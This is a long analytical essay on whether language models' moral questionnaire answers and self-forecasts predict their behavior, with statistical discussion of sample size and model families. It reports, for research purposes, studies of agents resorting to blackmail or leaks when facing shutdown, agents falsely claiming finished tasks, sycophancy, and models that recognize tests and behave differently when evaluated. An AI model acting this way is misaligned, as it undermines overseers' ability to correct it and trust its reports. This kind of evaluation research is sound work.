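Leaving out the implicit-bias task, which had a correlation of −.59, changes the average a lot, so the reason for leaving it out matters. Kocielnik and colleagues included the task as a control because people's automatic associations are partly involuntary, so their intentions shouldn't predict them in the usual way. They compare the negative correlation to what happens when people try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it.

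The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. One policy was to sort the words without bias and the other was to sort them quickly and intuitively. Suppose a model gives equally stereotyped answers in every run:

| Policy in the questions | Intention to follow it | Behavior | Match with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort without bias | High | Stereotyped | Poor |
| Sort by intuition | Low | Stereotyped | Good |

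High intentions match the model's behavior poorly and low intentions match it well, so the correlation is strongly negative even though the behavior never changed. The actual models came close to this, since most were heavily biased in both versions of the experiment. When the researchers compared matched runs using the raw bias score, only a weak relationship remained (.16).

On this reading, the models endorsed fairness and gave stereotyped answers regardless, but intending to be fair did not make them more biased. Their stated intentions failed more by overstating their fairness than by getting the ranking wrong. This is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a model's stated intentions to judge how biased it is.

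### What happened in separate conversations

Kocielnik's team then repeated the experiment with the same settings, but put the questions in one conversation and the task in another, so the model did the task without access to its earlier answers. The last two columns show how consistent a model's answers and its behavior under each setting were across the two versions.

| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behavior |
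| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy. The card game correlation was already weak, and its decline could be due to chance. Implicit bias hardly changed, which would be expected if the models were about equally biased in every run. A rough average of the three other tasks fell from .47 to .21.

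Honesty kept most of its correlation, but the average of .53 is misleading because three models had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven of the other eight were at .15 or below. The two honesty policies, stating confidence accurately and keeping it stable, are also not opposites. If models rated one higher and also happened to match it better, that alone would produce a positive correlation. When the researchers compared matched runs within the same conversation, the honesty correlation became −.37. They consider this check hard to interpret for policies that aren't opposites, and they call the honesty result provisional.

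With all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B had one of the strongest correlations in the same conversation, at .72, but it fell to −.14 in separate conversations.

Giving the models 30 different characters to play made their answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but it did not restore the link between their answers and their behavior. No model gained a clear correlation that it had lacked before, and the honesty correlation fell further, from .53 to .38. This matters for studies that mostly test models in character, like the one by Costa and colleagues, because a character can give a model distinctive and stable moral questionnaire answers without changing its behavior to match.

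### Why an earlier answer can create the link

A language model bases its next words on the text already in the conversation. If that text includes questions about independent judgment and the model's own favorable answers, they can work like a mild instruction to be independent. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming.

In the sycophancy tests, models that had first answered questions about independent judgment almost never gave in to disagreement in the same conversation, and 99.7% of runs received the lowest possible sycophancy score. When the questions were in a separate conversation, several of the same models changed their answers 75% to 100% of the time. Their stated intentions stayed fairly similar, so the change was mainly in behavior.

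A disposition is a tendency that a person or model has whether or not anyone has just asked about it. The same-conversation test can't detect one, because the questions may have produced the behavior they seem to predict. A safety tester who used only that test would conclude that these models resist social pressure, but the models would give in to users in conversations without the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for safety tests. Priming a model with a few questions about independence might still be an easy way to make it less sycophantic, but it wouldn't measure the model's disposition.

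People can also try to be consistent with answers they have just given. But that can't easily explain links that last for weeks, such as the one between Honesty-Humility and cheating, or for years, as in Dickinson's experiment with lost bonuses.

### Can a model forecast its own behavior?

The experiments so far mostly asked models about their traits, attitudes or intentions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior. They used nine existing tests to measure how often models did things such as lie under pressure, discriminate, act sycophantically or misuse tools in different situations. They then asked each model how often it would do these things in each situation. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates means that the model correctly identified the situations in which it behaves worse.

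The study tested 12 models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. When the models received only a description of the situation, their direct forecasts correlated with their behavior at .04. The correlation rose to .22, the best result from descriptions alone, when the models judged which of two situations would produce more of the behavior. It was .24 when they saw the exact test questions before making a forecast.

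None of this proves that the models were using knowledge about themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar asked them the same test questions about "capable AI agents in general", the answers correlated with behavior at .28, slightly higher than when the questions were about the model itself. Each model's forecasts also correlated almost as well with the other models' behavior (.25) as with its own (.27). The models seem to have a rough idea of how AI systems behave and to give much the same answer when asked about themselves. The most advanced models in the study were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

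Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general. On tests of harmful behavior, their forecasts from descriptions were 15 percentage points lower. Epley and Dunning found that people flatter themselves in much the same way. However, human studies of this kind mostly compare people with one another, including the one that found .51 for students' voting forecasts, so there is no good human benchmark for the correlations of .04 to .22.

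In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday tasks such as planning a trip or limiting a child's tablet use. The agents could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions. The researchers recorded 4,644 runs by 18 models and classified each run on 23 behaviors, such as whether the agent stated its assumptions and when it searched for information. They also gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice questionnaire about how they typically behave.

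On average, a model's answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to guessing at 34.8%. The average is about 26% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which is roughly similar in strength to a correlation of .20, which gets predictions about 20% of the way from a coin flip to perfect.

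Random guessing may be too easy a standard, though. If most agents typically behave alike, a model could beat chance by describing an average agent, as the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study seem to have done. Song and colleagues did not report how well one model's answers match another model's behavior, which would help show whether a model's answers describe itself or an average agent.

### Moral content and real actions

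The table groups the studies by what they compared. The last column gives the closest human results available, some of which are only loosely comparable.

| Study | Moral content | Behavior measured | Result | Closest human result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Models compared with each other** | | | | |
| Jung and colleagues, 16 models | Yes | Written advice | Negative or weakly positive | .20 for care and fairness scores and a small act for charity |
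| Andric, 24 models | Yes | Hypothetical choices | .36, not significant | .17 for moral identity and observed acts |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues, 25 models | Partly (empathy) | Written advice | Often failed to predict the ranking | .12 for empathy and economic games |
| Contreras, 25 models | No | Written responses | .09 on average | .25 for moral identity and other people's reports |
| **Runs, situations or habits within one model** | | | | |
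| Kocielnik and colleagues, 11 models, same conversation | Partly | Answers and game choices | .40, or .25 with implicit bias | .47 for intentions and behavior |
| The same, separate conversations | Partly | Answers and game choices | .53, −.07, .12 and −.66 | .47 for intentions and behavior |
| Blandfort and Pawar, 12 models | Partly | Written responses and tool use | .04 to .22 from descriptions | No close match |
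| Song and colleagues, 14 models | No | Actions and responses in tool-using tasks | 50.9% agreement, 33.3% by chance | No close match |

Only Jung's team used an established moral questionnaire. Andric's scale was about altruism, which is also clearly moral. Kocielnik's sycophancy task used moral dilemmas, but the questions were about giving in to other people's opinions. Kocielnik's honesty task was about confidence in factual answers rather than lying. Blandfort and Pawar measured some moral conduct, including lying and discrimination, but mostly asked for forecasts of behavior.

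Most of the studies measured behavior as text. That need not be a weakness when the text is advice, since advice is a large part of what a chatbot does and a user may act on it, but nobody acts on a model's choice of "A" in an imaginary scenario. For agents, runs in which a model used tools are more relevant, and only the last two studies in the table included them.

None of these studies compared a moral questionnaire with what an agent did. The closest result comes from one of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests, which placed models in simulated scenarios involving blackmail and leaked information. In that test, the models' direct forecasts correlated with their behavior at .19. On two tests of whether agents follow a company's rules, the correlations were .01 and .08.

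## Which causes of the human gap also apply to language models?

Until researchers compare moral questionnaires with what agents do, the human evidence is one of the few guides to how far to trust a model's answers. In an appendix to their critique of questionnaires, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that because people often act differently from how they answer, nobody should assume without substantial evidence that AI systems are free of the same problem. This argument puts the burden of proof on those who use the questionnaires, but it doesn't show that models have the problem, or that they have it for the same reasons as people.

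The human studies they cite include the experiment with money and electric shocks, the research on ethics professors, and the 2018 mouse experiment. The mouse experiment's data were too imprecise to support their claim that dilemma answers are "simply not predictive" of real decisions. They also don't mention the later experiment with human victims, in which answers did predict choices. With that study included, the analogy suggests that a model's answers may contain a little information about its conduct. This correction doesn't undermine their case against using questionnaires for agents, which rests mainly on the differences between answering a question and acting as an agent.

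### From answers to agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that inferring a broad tendency such as safety from a model's answers requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the answers carry over to the model's behavior inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. The second, situation-generalization, is that the model's behavior in some situations is a good guide to its behavior in the other situations that matter.

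They illustrate the first assumption with a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short text in which a new version will replace it tomorrow and it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. An agent in that company would instead receive a fire safety policy, chat messages about lunch, a list of files and a cheerful email about the new version. Nobody would point out which facts matter or suggest copying anything. The agent would have to think of copying itself and then do it over many steps, each depending on the result of the last.

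Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a case in which a model's answers didn't match its actions. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model (one with tendencies its developers don't want) standard training on human preferences. Afterward it behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a tester who relied on chat would have missed the problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call such evidence preliminary and consider scaffold-generalization an open empirical question.

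Even tests that observe behavior directly can fail to predict behavior in other situations. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios resembling those in nine existing tests and checked whether models' behavior in the new scenarios predicted their behavior in the originals. The average correlation was only .14, though it reached .56 for the test involving blackmail and leaks. Asking the models which of two situations would produce more of a behavior gave slightly better predictions on average (.22). The generated scenarios may have differed from the originals in important ways, but the result suggests that replacing questions with a few realistic trials won't be enough.

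### Two ways to read an answer

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider two reasons why an agent's answer might predict its conduct. On the direct reading, the model responds as if it were in the situation, so the internal states that produce its answer would also produce its action. On the indirect reading, the model's answer is its prediction of what it would do.

Most items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire neither give the model a situation to respond to nor ask it to predict what it would do. One item, for example, asks how relevant cruelty is to right and wrong. A dilemma that asks what the respondent would do comes closer to doing both.

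The direct reading doesn't require self-knowledge, but it does require the description to affect the model the same way the real situation would. People came close to meeting this requirement in the most lifelike version of the shock experiment, but a two-sentence dilemma is much less like what an agent would encounter.

The indirect reading requires the model to have accurate information about its own behavior and report it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that it has this information. People have watched themselves act for years, but a model first learns from text written before it existed, which contains no record of its own behavior. Later training gives it little reason to learn to predict itself, and it normally remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. A brief description of a situation also fits many real ones, so an accurate forecast would have to average over all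 of them, including rare ones in which the model does something disastrous.

Some evidence suggests that models have self-knowledge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own past responses predicted those responses better than other models trained on the same responses. But the models were predicting simple things, such as the second character of an answer. In another 2025 study, by Betley and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code could describe that tendency without being trained to describe it.

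Blandfort and Pawar found much less when they asked about behavior across many situations. Even when they showed models a record of their own past behavior, the models' forecasts for other situations correlated with their actual behavior at only .19. A separate model that read the same record did better, at .28. Using the average behavior of the other models as the forecast gave .53. Training four models on their own records improved some forecasts, but it also changed how the models behaved, so the forecasts partly described their behavior before training.

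Similarity between models may explain some of the poor forecasts, but not all of them. On factual questions, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so there was little to predict about any one model. On the tests of whether agents follow a company's rules, most of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, but direct forecasts were still close to useless.

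A fluent self-description can therefore be misleading. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) warns that models can produce convincing introspective answers from the text they have learned rather than from knowledge of themselves. Models can also be wrong about whether they have finished a task. In a two-week trial described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers interacted with agents that could use email and run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't.

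### Causes that people and models probably share

Poor compatibility between question and act is the clearest shared cause. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote an item from an existing test in which a model, as a babysitter, must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Nearly any model will choose safety, which reveals little about the advice it would write for a tired parent. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that judging ready-made responses can give different results from observing what a model writes freely. A closer match between question and act also seemed to help in the experiments by Kocielnik's team.

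Missing detail also matters for models. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added a detail to each, for example that the hostages were the respondent's family, that there were terrified screams, or that the killing would prevent greater loss of life. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. In a small survey of 132 people, the shifts were similar, at 8 to 12 points. People responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to consequences.

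The models predictably shifted toward breaking the rule, because every added detail was a reason to break it. Details that favored the rule might have had the opposite effect. Models that usually kept to the rules shifted about as much as those that didn't, which is the more useful finding. If that holds more generally, short dilemmas could give the wrong rate of rule-breaking and still rank models in roughly the right order, as in the invented example where everyone cheats in six more rounds than they forecast.

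A third shared cause is that people and models both tend to give answers that sound good. For example, in Blandfort and Pawar's study, models forecast 9 percentage points less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, even when they could see the exact test questions. They also forecast more correct answers to factual questions for themselves than for agents in general, so they weren't just giving low numbers about themselves. Models may give answers that sound good for a different reason than people, who often want to make a good impression. Developers train models on human ratings, which can reward answers that please the rater.

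Flattering answers can also make the ranking useless. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed, whatever the subject. It did abandon some, more often in some subjects than in others, but a forecast of 0% for every subject couldn't show where the problem was worse. The written version of the shock experiment had the same weakness.

The last shared cause is pressure from the situation. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave agents harmless business goals in a fictional company and access to email and sensitive information. When the company's plans conflicted with those goals, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. The same models did well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that the blackmail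 rate reached 96% in some cases where the agent faced shutdown.

This is strong evidence that good answers don't guarantee good conduct under pressure. It is weaker evidence about whether answers predict which models behave better, since the models with the best answers might still have blackmailed less often. The scenarios were also designed to create a conflict, so the rates don't show how often agents would blackmail someone in ordinary work.

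### Causes that are doubtful or absent

Models don't get tired, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research showing that models become less reliable over long interactions, possibly because earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. A questionnaire that puts each item in a new conversation can't detect this decline.

Language models also lack bodily fear and the kind of bodily reaction that may have stopped some students from cheating in Teper's study. Emotional language still affects models, as Sauter and Schirmer showed with vivid details, but a tester can put the same words in the question, which makes this part of the gap easier to close for models than for humans.

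Personal loss is harder to classify. A model that recommends giving away $50 loses nothing whether the choice is real or imaginary, so it lacks one of the main reasons that people are less generous than they say they would be. But personal loss didn't explain the whole human gap, and an agent can face something similar. In Lynch's experiment, behaving well could mean failing at an assigned goal or allowing a shutdown. It is unclear whether this resembles human self-interest or is just another instruction in the text.

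### Causes particular to language models

Small changes in how a question is presented can alter a model's answers far more than a person's. Jung's team found this when they reversed the order of the answer options in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that if a model gives different forecasts for two descriptions of the same situation, at least one forecast must be wrong.

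Some models give inconsistent ratings even when the wording stays the same. Costa and colleagues repeated each item of that questionnaire ten times for each character a model played. On the scale from 0 to 5, the standard deviation averaged about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.31 for DeepSeek V3. The randomness setting was low, so ordinary use may produce more variation. Claude's consistency makes its ratings easier to measure, but it is not evidence that they predict behavior.

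The role that a prompt assigns can matter much more. Without a role, the 15 models gave authority an average rating of 2.55 and purity 1.95. When they played one character, the averages rose to 4.58 and 4.40. Costa and colleagues picked out this character because its effect was large, but it shows a problem with giving a model a single score. Companies often assign their chatbots a role, and scores measured without one may not apply to those products. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that if a model is playing a character, its answers may describe what the character would do.

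Models may also be familiar with the questionnaire itself. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four published questionnaires. When asked which moral concern each item of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures, the models scored .95 on average (1 is perfect, and guessing would score about .20). When told to produce a particular score on an item, they missed it by 0.68 points on average, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

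Much of this doesn't require having seen the questionnaire, since anyone who understands English can tell that an item about cruelty concerns care. When the models tried to reproduce the items from memory, their versions resembled the originals less than a plain description of the moral concern did. Han and colleagues also asked the models to aim for a score, so they didn't show that models do this unprompted. People can fake their answers too, but few have read the scoring instructions and the research on what a good score looks like.

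### When a model recognizes a test

People usually know when they are filling in a questionnaire or taking part in an experiment, and that can change what they do. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares models' recognition of tests to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Models differ in that their developers rely on tests to forecast behavior in millions of later conversations, where the signs of a test will be missing.

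Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this recognition inside six models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two, then checked whether this difference could separate real user requests from questions in an honesty test. When they compared one real request with one test question, the test question got the more test-like score over 70% of the time in every model, at the part of the network where the method worked best, compared with 50% by chance.

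At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognized a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one. Reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has recognized a test. But test questions and user requests also differ in style, so the signal may partly reflect how benchmark questions are written.

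Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Linear Control of Test Awareness* strengthened or weakened models' internal signal of test awareness and found significant effects on safety that varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But stated recognition may be the wrong measure. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

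Test recognition is already affecting safety work. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess an advanced model because the model so often said it was being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, and that it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. The assigned role may matter too. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a character designed to be wary of exploitation suspected a test most openly, asking whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". The researchers ran each item only once, all in one conversation, so this is just an illustration.

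The worst case for research on predictive validity is a model that recognizes both the questionnaire and the behavioral test as tests. It could give caring answers and then act carefully, so its answers would match its test behavior, but neither would show how it behaves with real users. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't rule this out, and that it might explain why some advanced models almost never misbehaved in their agent tests.

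### Reasons to expect a closer link than in people

There is also reason to expect models' answers to predict their behavior better than people's answers do. A person may answer a questionnaire and act months apart, in different moods and bodily states and with different memories in mind. With a model, the same network produces both the questionnaire answers and the text that the scaffold turns into an agent's commands. If the developer doesn't change the model or its settings, differences between answer and action must come mostly from differences in the input. Testers can copy an agent's input in full, which nobody can do with a person's situation.

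The same network can still behave quite differently when given different inputs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 study of a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When asked, GPT-4, now an old model, could explain that the players should take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played. Making the question more like the real input should narrow this kind of gap, but a question that includes the agent's full input, tools and many steps is no longer much like a questionnaire.

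The other advantage is that researchers can test a model many times. Costa and colleagues needed 30,000 requests for each model, which would be impossible with a human respondent. If a single answer had a reliability of only .30, the average of 100 comparable answers would have a reliability of .98. A model also starts each new conversation without remembering its earlier answers, so it can't try to stay consistent with them the way a person might.

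Repetition removes random error, but it can't correct an answer that is wrong in the same way every time. The forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study were fairly consistent when repeated but still predicted behavior poorly. Averaging over many different situations would help more, for both models and people.

Blandfort and Pawar list several studies in which models' stated preferences or values predicted behavior in particular settings, including one from 2026 by Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Blandfort and Pawar object that these studies didn't check whether a description of AI assistants in general would have predicted the behavior equally well. That objection matters most for claims about self-knowledge. A developer who only wants a forecast can use an accurate answer even if it isn't specific to the model, but someone choosing between two models needs answers that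 distinguish them.

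## How strong a prediction should be expected from a language model's moral questionnaire?

A correlation of .20 between a language model's questionnaire score and a single act would be an ordinary result, about as strong as psychologists usually find in people.

### What the human figures imply

The expected strength of the prediction depends on how closely the questions match the behavior and how much behavior the researcher observes. The ranges in the last column are inferences from the human studies, not published benchmarks.

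| Comparison | Human evidence | Expected correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad questionnaire and one act | Most studies of observed behavior | .15 to .25 |
| Broad questionnaire and the average of ten or more acts | The same studies, adjusted for more reliable measurement | .25 to .45 |
| Question matched to the act | Schwartz's volunteering study; studies of intentions | .30 to .45 |

For a single act that requires a real sacrifice, the correlation would probably be nearer .10.

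If a single act has a reliability of .30, averaging ten acts raises the reliability to .81 and multiplies the correlation between questionnaire and behavior by √(.81/.30), or 1.64. A correlation of .15 would become .25, and one of .25 would become .41. With 30 acts, they would become .26 and .44. The gain is smaller if people behave consistently from one act to the next. With a reliability of .60 per act, averaging ten acts would raise a correlation of .25 only to .31.

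For matched questions, the lower end of the range is based on the .32 from Schwartz's volunteering study, and the upper end on the .46 for predicting objectively measured behavior from intentions and perceived control. Kocielnik and colleagues use a slightly wider human range, .25 to .50, as their benchmark. Trolley dilemmas don't really belong in this row, even though they involve a specific choice, because the experiments with real stakes replaced deaths with shocks or lost money, and the correlations were only about .10 to .20.

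Asking a model the same questions many times and averaging its answers could remove nearly all random error, but this would barely raise these figures, because random error lowers them only slightly for good human questionnaires.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people much the same test. Participants filled in a questionnaire about ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power. They then made many choices among possible responses to requests for advice from Reddit, with each response expressing a different value. Stated and chosen values correlated at .41 for people and .32 for models. These figures compare the ten values with one another, not the respondents, so they only appear to fit the second row of the table. On average, both groups rated benevolence above power and chose it more often, and a shared preference like that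 can produce a correlation even if the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between respondents.

### How many models would a study need?

Suppose a researcher tests 25 models and finds a correlation of .20. Fisher's transformation converts this to a z of 0.203, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.213 for 25 models. The 95% interval for z is 0.203 ± 1.96 × 0.213, which converts back to correlations from −.21 to .55. The result is therefore compatible with a questionnaire that weakly predicts the opposite of how models behave, and with one that predicts behavior better than almost any questionnaire given to humans.

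A similar formula gives the number of models a study needs for an 80% chance of a significant result:

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

Here z is the converted true correlation, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power.

| True correlation | Independent models needed for 80% power | Power with 25 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .10 | 783 | 8% |
| .20 | 194 | 16% |
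| .30 | 85 | 31% |
| .40 | 47 | 51% |
| .50 | 29 | 73% |

Contreras similarly estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as he had.

Small samples can also make a weak questionnaire look strong. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant. If the true correlation is .20, every significant positive result will be at least about double that. Journals that favor significant results would then publish mostly exaggerated ones.

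Some studies test even fewer models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation across six models, with an interval from about −.85 to .70, and rightly calls it inconclusive. It recommends testing at least 15 to 20 models in future work. But even 20 models would give 80% power only for a correlation of about .59 or larger, well above any in the table of expectations.

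### Models from one family are not separate cases

These calculations assume that each model is an independent case, as participants in a psychology experiment roughly are. But models from the same developer often share training data and methods. *LLM DNA* (2025) compared the behavior of 305 models and arranged them in a family tree, where models from the same series, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, were consistently close together.

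*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Two related Llama models did so in 97% of such cases. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so shared errors may be most common among the leading models that people most want to compare.

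If 25 related models provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval around a correlation of .20 widens to −.42 to .69. The 12 is only an example, since the true number depends on how similar the related models are on both the questionnaire and the behavior.

Model families can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose one company trains all its models to express concern for others and to refuse risky tasks, and another company does neither. Across the ten models they sell, care scores will predict refusals very well. Yet within each company, models with higher care scores may be no more likely to refuse. The correlation would then reflect only which company made each model, which is known without a questionnaire.

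*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a paper on how models represent different languages, describes a way to check whether a correlation only reflects differences between model families. The researchers shuffle the scores among all the models many times to see how often chance alone produces a correlation as strong as the real one, then repeat the test shuffling only within families. If the real correlation is still stronger than chance would usually produce, differences between families can't be the whole explanation. As another check, Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, and none of his conclusions changed.

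Researchers can normally fix a small human study by recruiting more participants, but there may not be 194 independently developed models of similar quality. Jung and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody has settled what a proper sample of models would be. Psychologists can sample from people who vary in genes, upbringing and experience, but it is less clear which differences between models should count as the equivalent.

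### When models hardly differ

Models may also be too similar for a questionnaire to rank them well. If respondents vary less on the questionnaire than the group in which researchers first measured the correlation, the expected new correlation is:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the original correlation, and u is the new group's standard deviation divided by the original group's. RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* gives the inverse formula, which estimates the original correlation from the restricted one. If models vary half as much as people (u = .5), a correlation of .40 becomes .21, and one of .20 becomes .10. A study would need roughly four times as many models to detect the smaller correlation as to detect the original.

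*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows the effect in real data. Scores on two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlated at .66. Among students who scored above 1200 on the SAT, SAT scores varied about half as much and the correlation was .43, compared with the .41 that the formula predicts.

The .5 is an assumption, because nobody has established that models vary half as much as people on moral questionnaires. Huang's team did find that models' choices varied much less than people's. Across the ten values, the correlation between two models' choice frequencies was at least .99 for every pair, while for pairs of people it ranged from −.79 to .98. Part of that difference comes from random error, which makes the people look more varied than they are, because each person made only about 107 choices and most models made tens of thousands.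 The models' answers to the values questionnaire were also somewhat less uniform than their choices.

The formula also assumes that behavior is as scattered around the trend in the new group as in the old one. Testers can reduce part of that scatter in models by repeating each test, so the correlation need not be low even when the models are similar. But if the remaining differences in behavior are unrelated to the questionnaire, repetition won't raise the correlation.

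Researchers who find a low correlation among similar models may want to correct it upward. Employers have a good reason to make such corrections, because they can compare test scores with job performance only among the people they hired but want to know how well the test works among all applicants. In *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017) give an example in which a correlation of .30 becomes .53 after a correction for halved variation. They also warn that corrected correlations are less precise.

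A company can choose only among the language models that exist, so it needs the uncorrected figure. The corrected figure describes an imaginary market in which models differ as much as people do, which is relevant to whether the questionnaire could work in principle.

### Ranking models and finding one model's weak spots

Answers can identify the situations in which one model behaves worst and still mislead someone choosing between models, as this invented example shows. Two models forecast how often they will deceive a user in three situations:

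| | Negotiating a price | Reporting a mistake | Writing an advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, forecast | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Model A, actual | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Model B, forecast | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Model B, actual | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Each model's forecasts put the three situations in the right order, so the correlation within each model is 1. A developer could use the forecasts to decide which situation to fix first. But a buyer who chose the model with the lower forecasts would get Model A, which deceives users far more often.

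Studies of a single model can have larger samples, because writing 194 situations is much easier than finding 194 independent models. The situations must differ substantially, though, since a hundred versions of one negotiation are as closely related as models from one family. Even a precise result for one model may not hold for another. The human ranges above don't apply to these studies, because they come from comparisons between people. A fair human benchmark would have to follow each person through many situations.

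### What should count as good enough?

Kocielnik's team uses human correlations as the standard for models. If a questionnaire's scores correlate with behavior at .20 in people, someone who expects .50 from a model may attribute a weakness of the questionnaire to the model.

How well questionnaires predict people's behavior is a fair standard for the scientific question of whether models' answers are as informative as people's, but the comparison assumes that a score means the same thing for both. Ye and colleagues call this construct equivalence and consider it a particularly fundamental concern. The human figure is a weaker safety standard because it doesn't measure how much accuracy a hospital or a bank needs.

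Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want a higher standard. They argue that "there is no shortcut" and that good assessments have to test agents in realistic scenarios. A few lapses can matter a great deal for safety, and a questionnaire about general tendencies can easily miss them. Psychologists accept weak questionnaires partly because they can't expose someone to a thousand temptations and count the lapses. Testers can do this to a model without hurting anyone if the victims are simulated.

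Direct testing is cheap compared with research on people, but it costs more than a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that questionnaires are easier to set up, need much less computing power and produce answers that are easy to grade, but they think using an invalid test is worse than the extra expense. They also point out that other companies can build a developer's model into agents that the developer doesn't control, so even a realistic test covers only some of the ways people will use the model. The fairest comparison is therefore between a questionnaire and the imperfect direct tests that the same money would buy.

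They do allow that a well-designed questionnaire might be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat, where the model produces only text. They would also accept a questionnaire for agents if researchers first demonstrated its validity.

A third view is that the standard should depend on the use. A safety team with 500 situations to examine and time for only 50 could use answers that correlate at .20 with behavior to decide where to start, because a wrong lead would waste only one test. The same correlation would be far too weak to justify letting an agent manage a hospital's drug orders without supervision. Contreras makes a similar distinction, offering his questionnaire for research but not for certifying safety or choosing between models.

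This view is the most convincing of the three, because a correlation's practical value depends only on the decisions it improves and the mistakes it allows. For agents that could do serious harm, this view leads to nearly the same conclusion as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's position.

### Screening for a rare harmful act

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents with different models, instructions and tools, and ten of them would leak confidential data. The company gives every agent a moral questionnaire and inspects the 100 with the worst scores. Assume that questionnaire scores and the tendency to leak both follow a bell curve, and that the ten leakers are the agents with the strongest tendency. The table shows what the company can expect if the correlation between the two is 0, .20 or .40.

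| | No link | r = .20 | r = .40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leakers among the 100 inspected | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless agents inspected | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Leakers missed | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Share of leakers among the other 900 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Inspections needed to find nine of the ten | 900 | about 770 | about 550 |

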